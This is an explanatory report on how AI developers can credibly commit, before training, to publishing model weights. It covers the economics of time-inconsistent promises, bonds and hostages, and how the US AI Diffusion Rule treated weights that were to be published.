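# How an AI developer can commit, before training, to publishing model weights

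## What is promised, to whom, and when

A release commitment is an AI developer's promise, made before it finishes training a model, to publish the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run, study or change the model without the developer's help. Regulators, public funders, cloud companies and customers act on such promises, sometimes a year before any weights are available.

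### What a training run produces

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers arrive at the weights. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own the chips they train on. Others use a compute provider, a company or public body that supplies computing power, usually by renting out a cluster.

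Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. Pre-training produces a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of text but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. The developer trains it further on selected examples, rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, tests the result, and repeats these steps until the test results are satisfactory. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

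A developer that has promised to publish "the model" could release the base model, the finished assistant or some checkpoint in between, and these differ greatly in value to the people waiting for them. None of these files is a complete product. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A set of weights doesn't include the interface, the content processing or the web access.

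### Open weights, open source and access through an interface

Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. The table condenses them and adds whether the developer can later withdraw what it has shared.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They cannot use the model | Nothing to withdraw |
| An app or website | Use the model through that app only | Yes |
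| A programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Yes |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights | Yes |
| The weights | Download, run and modify the model | No |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence | No |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | All of this, for any purpose | No |

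An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", which is a stronger claim. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, also asks for a recipe describing the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Licences also vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as having unrestricted open weights and Google's Gemma 4 31B as having open weights with restrictions on use.

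Having the weights is also not enough to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a component from access to it, meaning the hardware, skills and documentation people need to use it. The paper estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000, not including servers. Many outsiders will therefore use an open-weight model through a hosting company. Publishing the weights lets them choose which company, or host the model themselves if they have the means.

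### Publication is final and a promise is not

Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, but Bengio and colleagues note that this deters only casual users, since determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer permanently gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

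The same permanence is much of what users like about open weights. According to AISI, they get a dependable base that the provider cannot change or discontinue.

A promise to publish lacks this permanence, because the developer can go back on it at any time before publication. Waiting keeps both options open, so even a developer with no bad intentions has some reason to delay publishing.

### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

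The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. American and European companies publish weights too. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December and compared it with, among others, Mistral Large 4 from France, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Seven of those eight were Chinese.

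Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka says, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing model could be larger.

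Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October, and AISI measured four to seven in July. The gap also depends a good deal on the choice of test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions.

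A developer's habits are only a rough guide to how it will release its next model. Alibaba is among the best-known publishers of open weights, yet the table from Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Models also age quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, though the model had not changed. Late publication has the same effect. If a model would have come out two months behind the frontier and its weights are three months late, it comes out five months behind. A promise without a date can therefore lose most of its value while the developer still intends to keep it.

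### Four dates

A commitment to publish weights involves four dates. The agreement is the day a developer obtains computing power and, as part of the deal, promises to publish the weights. The end of training is the day the finished weights exist. The due date is the day by which the developer has said it will publish them. Publication, which may never happen, is the day the public can download them.

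The European Commission asked for open weights before the model in question was trained. In February 2026 it opened a competition for one team to train a very large model on EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputers. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner would get up to 2.5% of the network's total computing capacity for a year, and the Commission expected open models in return. The conditions in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) asked for at least 400 billion parameters (roughly, 400 billion weights) and for "open weights and architecture".

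On 19 June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named a group led by the Italian company Domyn and announced that its model "will be openly available", which is the agreement or close to it. The announcement gave no publication date. Six days later, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, gave a deadline of one year, according to the Reuters journalist Marchandon in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. The model is therefore due by about the end of June 2027, and training would have to end before then.

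The wording varies a little between statements. Cineca's notice refers to open weights, the Commission uses "openly available", and Domyn (2026) uses "open-source", which Sharka strengthened to "fully open-source". If Sharka meant the Open Source Initiative's definition, Domyn has promised more than any of the sixteen releases Mozilla checked delivered. A download link would be enough to satisfy the looser meaning that most people use.

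The funder's position is weak because it pays from the agreement onward but can't know whether it got what it paid for until publication. The computing grant runs for one year, and the model is due in about one year. If the machines became available soon after the selection, the developer will have used nearly all of the grant by the due date, leaving the funder almost nothing to withhold.

Between the promise and the release, a compute provider may notice that the training run has finished, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer still intends to publish. In July 2026, AISI was waiting for the weights of Kimi K3 before testing it. Moonshot had announced their release for the end of that month. Mozilla's 1 September ranking of leading models has a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped". Even a missed due date doesn't prove that the developer has decided against publishing,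 since it can always describe a refusal as a delay.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government commit money in advance to American developers of open-weight models and pay only on delivery. This protects the funder, but the developer then has to find computing power elsewhere, and whoever supplies it may be relying on the same promise.

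### Who relies on the promise

A law or regulator may exempt a developer from some duty, such as reporting to the authorities, because its model will be open to public inspection. If the exemption applies during training, the developer benefits before the public can inspect the model.

Public funders that give computing time, as in the European case, do not always ask for weights in return. In an earlier EU competition, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of chip time on two supercomputers. According to the website of LUMI, one of the two machines, the winners were "expected" after twelve months either to release their models for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings, so a winner could meet the expectation without releasing its model.

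A compute provider gives access to its machines at a discount or for free. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* offers researchers free use of a cluster of more than 1,000 of the company's AI chips and expects them to share the results through "peer-reviewed publications, open source code, blog posts, or other means". This, too, is a general request for openness that a blog post would satisfy, so a provider that wants the weights published has to ask for that specifically. The provider may have more at stake than the value of the computing time if its own legal position depends on what the customer later does with the model.

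Customers and outside developers write software around a model, collect data to adapt it and train their staff, sometimes using the developer's API while they wait for the weights. Amazon reports that customers say open weights put them in control, because they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. If the developer never publishes the weights, the work they have already done ties them to a single supplier, which they were trying to avoid. They are also the least protected of the four groups, since most have no agreement with the developer about publication.

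### Three questions that people run together

Someone deciding whether to rely on a release commitment can look to the developer's public statements and past releases for some evidence of whether it is sincere. But a developer that is sincere when it makes the agreement may change its mind before publication.

Even a developer that made the promise honestly may no longer want to publish when the due date arrives. By then it will know how good the model is and what it could earn by keeping the weights private, and its managers or investors may have changed.

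The developer may also be unable to publish. It may run out of money before training ends, and Hedlin notes that some open-weight companies report trouble raising capital, because investors think less of a business that gives away its main product. The law may also change. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A developer that had promised to publish weights that autumn would have had little control over the outcome.

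Whether a developer publishes its weights depends directly only on whether it wants to and is able to when they are due. Suppose a funder is certain that the developer is sincere when it makes the promise, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it will still want to publish at the due date and, if it does, an 80% chance that it will be able to. The chance of publication is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The developer's sincerity is only evidence of what it will want later, and it may be rather weak evidence.

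Economists and lawyers call a commitment credible when others have reason to believe it because the developer either cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Credibility in this sense does not depend on good character. A cynical developer that would forfeit a large deposit may be more reliable than a sincere one that faces no penalty. But a deposit only changes the developer's incentives, so it will not secure the weights if the company goes bankrupt halfway through training.

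## Why a developer's reasons to publish can disappear once the model is trained

A developer usually promises open weights when it needs something, such as computing time, a grant or early customers. By the due date it already has these things, and publishing will not bring them in again. Publishing will also end its chance to charge for a model that nobody else has. The same managers can therefore have good reason to make the promise one year and break it the next, even if their values have not changed. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan when the planner announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

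### Floods and patents

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyzes the problem for governments. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, but would protect any houses there with dams and levees. It can announce that it will never pay for protection, but people who expect it to give in will build anyway. Once they have, protecting the houses is the better policy.

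Patents are a similar case. The prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent. Once an invention exists, the monopoly only makes it more expensive, so a government deciding at that point whether to grant a patent would refuse. A commitment to release weights also works by influencing what other people do before the release is due.

In the two-period version of the argument, S is what the planner wants to maximise, π₁ and π₂ are its choices in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ are what everyone else does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ that they expect. A planner who chooses π₂ in advance counts its direct effect on S, its effect through x₂, and also its effect through x₁, which is

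(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

By the second period, x₁ has already been decided, so a planner who chooses again leaves this term out. The planner will make the same choice as before only if the term is zero, which means that the expected policy did not influence anyone's earlier decisions or that those decisions did not matter to the planner. For a release commitment, π₂ is publication and x₁ is the compute provider's decision to supply the machines. The term is not zero if the provider relies on the promise to publish and the developer cannot train without the machines.

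In Kydland and Prescott's model, the planner has no reason by the second period to count an effect that occurred in the first. They stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the planner considers the whole future at every step.

### Hostages

One solution is to change what the developer will gain or lose later. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away. The bet makes his statement true, so the seller can believe it without judging his character.

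Schelling applies the same reasoning to promises. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It helps the corporation borrow money, because lenders can sue if they aren't repaid. A contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to make a convincing promise. A young AI company could be in the same position if its only valuable possession is the model it has yet to train.

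Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, extended the idea to ordinary trade, where a hostage is something of value that one party loses by backing out. In Williamson's model, a supplier buys equipment that is useless for any other customer, and the customer may later cancel the order. If the customer must then forfeit a sum equal to the cost of the equipment, the supplier can quote a lower price, because it no longer loses money when the customer cancels. Computing time resembles that equipment, since nobody can recover it after the training run. A developer that posts a bond should therefore get better terms than one that only gives its word.

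Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, states the condition in its simplest form, which is that the hostage must be worth more to the party that posted it than that party would gain by cheating. A holder can overestimate that worth. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, tells how King Stephen of England held a son of John Marshal hostage while John prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could have more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. A bond can likewise be too small or have a holder who will not collect it.

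### The developer's inequality

Four quantities decide whether a developer keeps its promise. O is the value to it of publishing, which might come from goodwill, improvements by outsiders or sales of related services. R is the reputation it would lose by breaking the promise. B is the bond, money that it deposits in advance and loses if it does not publish. C is the value of keeping the model closed. A developer that publishes gets O and takes back its bond. A developer that withholds the weights gets C but loses R and B. It therefore publishes if O is at least C − R − B, or

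O + R + B ≥ C

A developer's sincerity affects the inequality only in that it may lead the developer to put a higher value on publishing or on its good name. Schelling points out that reputation can support a commitment only if other people can see the outcome, and Raub mentions "golden opportunity" cases, where the gain from cheating is so large that the prospect of later punishment is not enough to deter it.

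C is the main difficulty because nobody knows it before training. It depends on how well the model turns out and how good competing models are by then.

This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. Let O be 20 and R be 30, and let C turn out to be 10, 40, 90 or 300 with equal probability.

| Value of keeping the model closed (C) | No bond (O + R + B = 50) | Bond of 50 (O + R + B = 100) | Bond of 250 (O + R + B = 300) |
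|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 40 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 90 | Withholds | Publishes | Publishes |
| 300 | Withholds | Withholds | Publishes, but only just |

Without a bond, the developer keeps its promise in two of the four cases. It does so in three with a bond of 50 and in all four with a bond of 250. If it had promised nothing, it would have no reputation to lose by withholding the weights and would publish only when C was 10. So a promise without a bond can still change the developer's decision, but only when the developer would gain little by breaking it.

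The models the developer withholds are the most valuable ones. Without a bond, the two models it publishes have a combined C of 50, and the two it withholds have a combined C of 390. C measures value to the developer, not to the public, but the two probably rise together, since customers pay most for a closed model when no open one can do the same work. A funder that backed many such developers might see half of them publish and still get little of what it wanted.

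The bond has to be large enough for the highest values of C, which are the ones people know least about before training. The average C of 110 suggests a bond of 60, but that secures only the same three cases as a bond of 40. If C could reach 1,000, even a bond of 250 would fail in the case that mattered most.

### What the bond costs

If the developer could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, tying up 250 for 18 months costs it 250 × 0.10 × 1.5, or 37.5. If the deposit account pays 4% interest, the cost falls to 22.5.

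The developer also gives up the option of staying closed. When C is 90 and there is no bond, it withholds the model and gets 60 after the damage to its reputation. With a bond of 250, it publishes and gets 20, a loss of 40. When C is 300, the bond leaves it with 20 instead of 270, a loss of 250. Each of these cases has a one-in-four chance, so the expected loss from the two is 72.5. Adding the 37.5 brings the expected cost of the bond to 110. A bond of 50, calculated the same way, costs the developer 30, so ensuring that it also publishes when C is 300 costs another 80. It will agree to the larger bond only if its promise then brings in at least 80 more, perhaps in free computing time.

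A bond can also be too large. In Raub's fuller model, the size of a hostage (here, the bond) has an upper limit if the party that posted it might lose it through bad luck. Suppose a developer posts a bond of 250 and always wants to publish, but has a one-in-five chance of being unable to because it runs out of money or the law changes. Its expected loss is 50, even if it does nothing wrong.

Who receives a forfeited bond also matters. Suppose the money would go to the compute provider, and C turns out to be 90. The developer would gain 40 by staying closed if it could avoid the forfeit, so it might offer the provider 20 to waive the bond. A provider with no interest in open weights would accept, since it gets nothing if the developer publishes. Schelling saw this weakness in the house example, where the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. Bets with many people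 are harder to cancel, because buying them all out may cost too much.

Williamson adds that a holder who would keep forfeited money may contrive a breach to collect it. Sending the money to a charity would remove that temptation, but the provider would then get no compensation for the computing time it had supplied.

### Why nobody can check an intention

A developer that means to publish and one that doesn't will make the same announcement, because neither loses anything by making it. Access to internal plans would help outsiders tell them apart only a little, since even sincere managers draw up those plans before they know C. Schelling advises writing a bargain in terms of something people can observe when nobody can observe whether the other side is keeping its word.

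Outsiders can still look for evidence of what the developer will want later, and they should ask how hard that evidence would be to fake. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), a paper on international relations, distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied them to AI. The sender pays a sunk cost at the start whatever happens, and an instalment cost later. A sender that ties its hands accepts a cost that it pays only if it breaks its word. A reducible cost is paid at the start but can be recovered over time. In Quek's experiments, all four made signals more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. A refundable bond, which combines tied hands with something like a reducible cost, is a stronger signal than most of what developers offer.

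Past releases are expensive to fake, since the developer had to train real models and give them away. But they may only show what the developer does when C is low. If the developer in the example had already released models worth 10 and 40, it would still withhold one worth 90 despite its perfect record. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), companies often use old or lightweight models as free samples to draw users to their platforms. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI published the code and weights of GPT-1 but kept its weights closed from GPT-3 onwards, though it has since released some open models as well.

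*Open Weight Durability*, a blog post from September 2026, says that the leaders of open-weight companies seem sincere but would probably publish less if keeping weights closed paid better. Its example is Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The post also expresses doubt that a Chinese company would release a model that beat the best closed ones. This is one person's guess, but the inequality leads to the same conclusion, because C rises sharply when a model takes the lead.

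Spending on the release itself, such as on documentation, legal checks and staff to help outside users, is a sunk cost and usually a small one. By the due date the money is gone whatever the company decides, so it hardly affects the decision, except by making publication a little easier. Even a developer with no intention of publishing would spend $1 million this way to get $50 million of computing time.

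Terms agreed with investors could be stronger if a charter or shareholders' agreement requires publication. But if managers and investors can waive the requirement between them, a developer that doesn't intend to publish can easily agree to it, because everyone with the power to enforce it gains from dropping it when C is high. Non-profit developers have no shareholders to press for a waiver. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) reports that non-profit and academic models have kept their commitment to openness, but that private companies train most of the powerful open models.

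The developer's business model is the hardest signal to fake. A company wouldn't build a chip factory or a cloud service just to mislead a compute provider, and it can't easily drop such a business in the months between the promise and the due date. The business model also directly affects how much the developer will gain by publishing.

### Developers that profit from openness

Some developers may gain from publishing whatever C turns out to be, so they would have no time inconsistency to overcome and would not need a bond. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a competitive choice, which a company might make to reduce its costs or to enter markets where buyers care about price. Google designed TensorFlow, its free software for building AI models, to work easily with its own chips. Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models and charges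 for hosting them.

For such a developer, O has to rise along with C. Suppose O in the worked example is 20 plus half of C, and there is no bond. The developer publishes when C is 90, because O + R is 95, but not when C is 300, because O + R is only 200. To publish in all four cases, it would need to recover through openness about 83 cents of every dollar the closed model could have earned.

Hosting an open model probably doesn't earn its developer much. Once the weights are public, other cloud companies can host the model too, whereas a closed model leaves all the hosting to its developer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how sellers of closed software learned to profit from open-source programs. One of its examples is Amazon Web Services, which built a business on open software that it did not own. That example is more encouraging for hosting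 companies than for whoever paid to develop the software. Moonshot tries to recover some of the money through its licence for Kimi K3, which requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with it. Epoch AI's table showed that Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models available only through an API.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes openness using a mathematical model of a developer, a business customer that adapts the developer's AI model for users, and a rival that arrives later. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt now, but it makes the rival's easier to adopt later. If the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, it chooses full openness and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer's experience with the model makes the customer worth keeping, the developer restricts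 openness. With still more of this experience, the developer lowers its fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. Full openness is also the best choice if the developer and the customer are one company, committed to using its own model. Xu and colleagues count documentation and tools as openness as well as weights, so the result bears only indirectly on publishing weights. Still, it suggests that a company selling access to other businesses will be least open when it has customers worth keeping.

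Chip makers have a better reason to publish. Whoever hosts an open model needs chips, so a company that sells most of the chips profits from the model's spread without hosting anything. *Open Weight Durability* makes this argument for Nvidia. It is more sceptical of the older argument that outside programmers benefit a developer by building tools for its models, because most of those tools now work with closed models too. But even for a chip maker, O may stop rising, because another open model will hardly increase sales if customers already want more chips than the company can supply.

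A provider could use a bond to find out which developers would publish anyway. Suppose a chip maker would publish in all four cases of the example. Losing the option to stay closed costs it nothing, so a bond of 250 costs it only the 37.5 for tying up the money, while the same bond costs the ordinary developer 110. If a provider offered an extra 60 in computing time for adding the bond to the promise, the chip maker would accept and the ordinary developer would refuse. This fits Raub's finding that a hostage reveals who is reliable only if posting it costs the reliable party less, where the costs include lost flexibility. The provider would then know which developer to trust, but it would have paid an extra 60 for weights that the chip maker would have published anyway.

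## Laws that treat a model differently if its weights will be published

If a law exempts developers of open-weight models from some restriction or paperwork, a developer will want the exemption from the day it rents the computing power. If it gets the exemption that early, the law gives it a reason to publish the weights only if the authorities can still take something away from it when publication is due.

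The clearest example is an American rule that companies never had to obey. In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

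### Weights as an export

US export law covers files as well as goods, so sending a set of weights abroad can require a licence. The rule created a new category of controlled item, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual calculations). The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and preparing data. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, this threshold was roughly double what developers had used for the most advanced models of the time, so the rule did not cover existing models.

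Exporting 4E091 weights to any country required a licence or an exception. BIS made an exception, with security conditions, for companies based in the United States or 18 listed countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, Italy and Taiwan. If the recipient or its ultimate parent was based anywhere else, BIS would normally refuse a licence. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the countries left off the list included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the EU.

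BIS claimed authority over any 4E091 weights produced outside the United States on chips under US export control, so training a model abroad did not by itself exempt it from the rule. Gibson Dunn expected few closed models to fall outside this authority, though it doubted that BIS could enforce the claim.

The export controls exempted open-weight models if their weights were "published" as defined in section 734.7(a) of the export regulations, which roughly means available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Offering the weights for download might therefore not be enough. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* says that whether an open-weight model qualified would depend on the terms of its licence.

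The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that open weights helped small companies, safety researchers and people working on defences against cyberattacks. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, but that the government would keep watching and might act later. A developer that promised in 2025 to publish in 2026 therefore also took the risk that the exemption would not last.

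Under the rule, a developer that wanted to send its weights privately to a customer in Singapore needed a licence that it would probably not get, but it needed no licence to post the same weights on a public website, where anyone, including people in Singapore and China, could download them. Tighter restrictions on closed weights therefore increased the benefit to a developer of being treated as open.

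### A threshold that could move

BIS did not want to control closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. A second exclusion therefore covered any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it exceeded the original limit. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the limit could rise as developers published better models.

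A company could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide.

Because the threshold moved, one developer could end the controls on an unrelated developer's closed weights by publishing a better model. This could happen in the middle of a training run, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months and a large run can take that long. The change would benefit the compute provider, but the provider could not have counted on it when it signed the agreement. The threshold could also fall back towards 10^26, because better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability.

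The rule also dealt with developers who take published weights and train them further without publishing the result. According to the preamble, the official explanation printed with the rule, the new weights stayed outside the control if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or no more than 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The fixed allowance is the higher of the two until that number reaches 8 × 10^25. If it were 4 × 10^26, the developer could add up to 10^26 operations. (The law firms' summaries give different figures. Perkins Coie has 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%, and WilmerHale has 10^25 or 10%.)

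This allowance was generous to a developer that published only its base model. The developer could usually turn that model into an assistant within the allowance and also export the assistant's weights freely without publishing them. It would have satisfied the export rule while giving little to customers waiting for the assistant.

### Cloud providers and approved data centres

Two parts of the rule put the compute provider at risk for what its customer did with the weights.

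BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that a sale may lead to an illegal export. The rule added Red Flag 28, which applied when a provider of rented computing power helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer that was based, or had its ultimate parent, outside the listed countries. The preamble gives the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary that rents a cluster in the United States and receives the weights from the provider when training ends. Nothing has left the country at that point, but the subsidiary can send the weights to its parent in seconds. If it does so without a licence, the provider may have aided and abetted the violation.

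In Red Flag 28, BIS allowed the provider to take the customer but told it to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. WilmerHale took the wording to mean that BIS thought it could hold providers liable under a section of the export regulations that imposes strict liability, under which a provider can be liable without having meant any harm. On that reading, a provider that asked and received an honest answer might still be liable if the customer later changed its mind.

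The second part was stricter. Data-centre companies could apply to become "validated end users", which let them receive large numbers of advanced chips abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. In return they had to accept a list of conditions. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces these in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). One condition barred the companies from training a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" for a cloud customer based outside the listed countries, unless BIS gave permission. It also barred them from training such a model for anyone at a site outside those countries. They could still let customers run finished models, and they could fine-tune a 4E091 model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. A company that broke the conditions could lose its validated status and its supply of chips.

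Buyers who obtained chips under the exception for listed countries similarly had to certify that they would not use the chips to give customers based outside those countries cloud access for training 4E091 models, unless BIS gave permission.

### The training comes first and the excuse comes later

Suppose a company in Singapore has an American subsidiary, which rents a cluster from a US cloud provider to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The subsidiary promises to publish the weights. The dates in the table are invented, and the example assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

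| Date | Position of the weights under the rule | What the provider knows about publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June: agreement | None exist yet | The customer has promised it |
| 1 November: the run, which began on 1 July, passes 10^26 operations | New checkpoints fall under 4E091 | The customer has promised it |
| 31 December: end of training | The customer receives finished weights that it may not export | The customer has promised it |
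| 31 March: due date | Still under 4E091 if unpublished | Whether the customer is late |
| Publication, if it happens | No longer under 4E091 | The customer has done it |

The provider has to decide on 1 June whether to accept the customer, and it finishes its work by 31 December. The weights would leave the category only if they were published, which may happen months later or never.

For the cloud provider in the United States, the offence would have been helping to bring about an unlicensed export. If the customer kept its word and the subsidiary kept the weights in the country until it published them, there was no such export, so the provider had done nothing wrong. For a validated data centre, the training itself was forbidden, so publishing the weights later would not obviously excuse the breach.

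A customer that intended to publish its weights could still break the rule before publishing them. If the subsidiary sent a checkpoint to its parent for testing in November, it would be exporting controlled weights, even if it planned to publish them in March. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule exempted regular employees of companies based in the listed countries, but a company from Singapore would have needed licences for some of its own engineers in California.

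The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain in the preamble, Red Flag 28 or the conditions for data centres how the customer could have proved on 1 June that it would publish. The questions and answers on the BIS page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* do not cover this either. The rule had a procedure for asking BIS to classify a model, but described it as a way to confirm that the model had used too few operations to fall under the control. It offered no similar way to confirm a plan to publish.

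The number of operations is much easier to establish in advance. BIS pointed out that developers fix a "compute budget" before training, and a provider can estimate the total from the size of the cluster and the length of the rental. The rule therefore combined a limit that both sides could predict when they signed with an exemption that depended on a later choice by one of them.

### What "intentional publication" meant

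The conditions for validated data centres ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which none of the conditions should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code."

This sentence protects publication and doesn't mention training. A provider might still read it as permission to train a 4E091 model for a foreign customer that intended to publish it, arguing that the exemption would otherwise be of little use, since nobody can publish a model without first training it. But the exemption has a use even if it doesn't cover training. The conditions also included strict rules on where data centres could store 4E091 weights and how they must guard them against theft. Read literally, those rules might have stopped a developer from uploading its own weights to a public site, and the exemption removes that difficulty. On this reading, "intentional"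 distinguishes a developer's decision to publish from a leak or a theft, and doesn't refer to future plans.

The second reading seems more natural, though no official or court ever had to choose between them. A provider that relied on the first would have risked its chip supply on one ambiguous sentence. That sentence also came at the end of the conditions for validated data centres, so it probably would not have helped a cloud provider facing Red Flag 28 or a chip buyer bound by the certificate.

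### How older export rules treat an intention to publish

Export law had already dealt with intentions to publish, because scientists also produce results months before they publish them. Two provisions of the US Export Administration Regulations protect research during that gap.

Section 734.7, which defines "published", includes the case of an author who sends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to journal editors, reviewers or conference organisers, intending it to become public if they accept it. The author doesn't need a licence to send it to a reviewer in another country. The exemption still applies if the journal rejects the paper, because the author only has to intend to publish on acceptance. Since the Diffusion Rule took its definition of "published" from this section, it may include the same exemption. But the exemption doesn't cover sending material to a company that rents out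 chips, because it is limited to particular kinds of recipients and purposes.

Section 734.8 is broader. It exempts technology and software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research here means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The section treats researchers as intending to publish their results to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. A sponsor may read the results first to check that they do not reveal confidential information it supplied, or to protect a patent if this causes only a temporary delay. If the researchers accept other limits on publication, the results lose the exemption until the limits end.

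This test is practical because an official can apply it by reading the research contract, without having to judge the researcher's intentions. It works well for universities, where scientists usually want to publish and the main danger is that a sponsor will stop them. An AI company may look free to publish because nobody else can stop it, but it could still choose to keep the weights closed. A company that expected to make that choice on commercial grounds would also struggle to show that its results were of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish.

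The test could count against a careful developer. If a developer lets an outside safety board block publication should the model prove dangerous, it has accepted a restriction, so it may no longer "intend" to publish in the sense of section 734.8. A developer that kept the decision entirely to itself would have a better claim to the exemption, although outsiders would have less reason to trust it.

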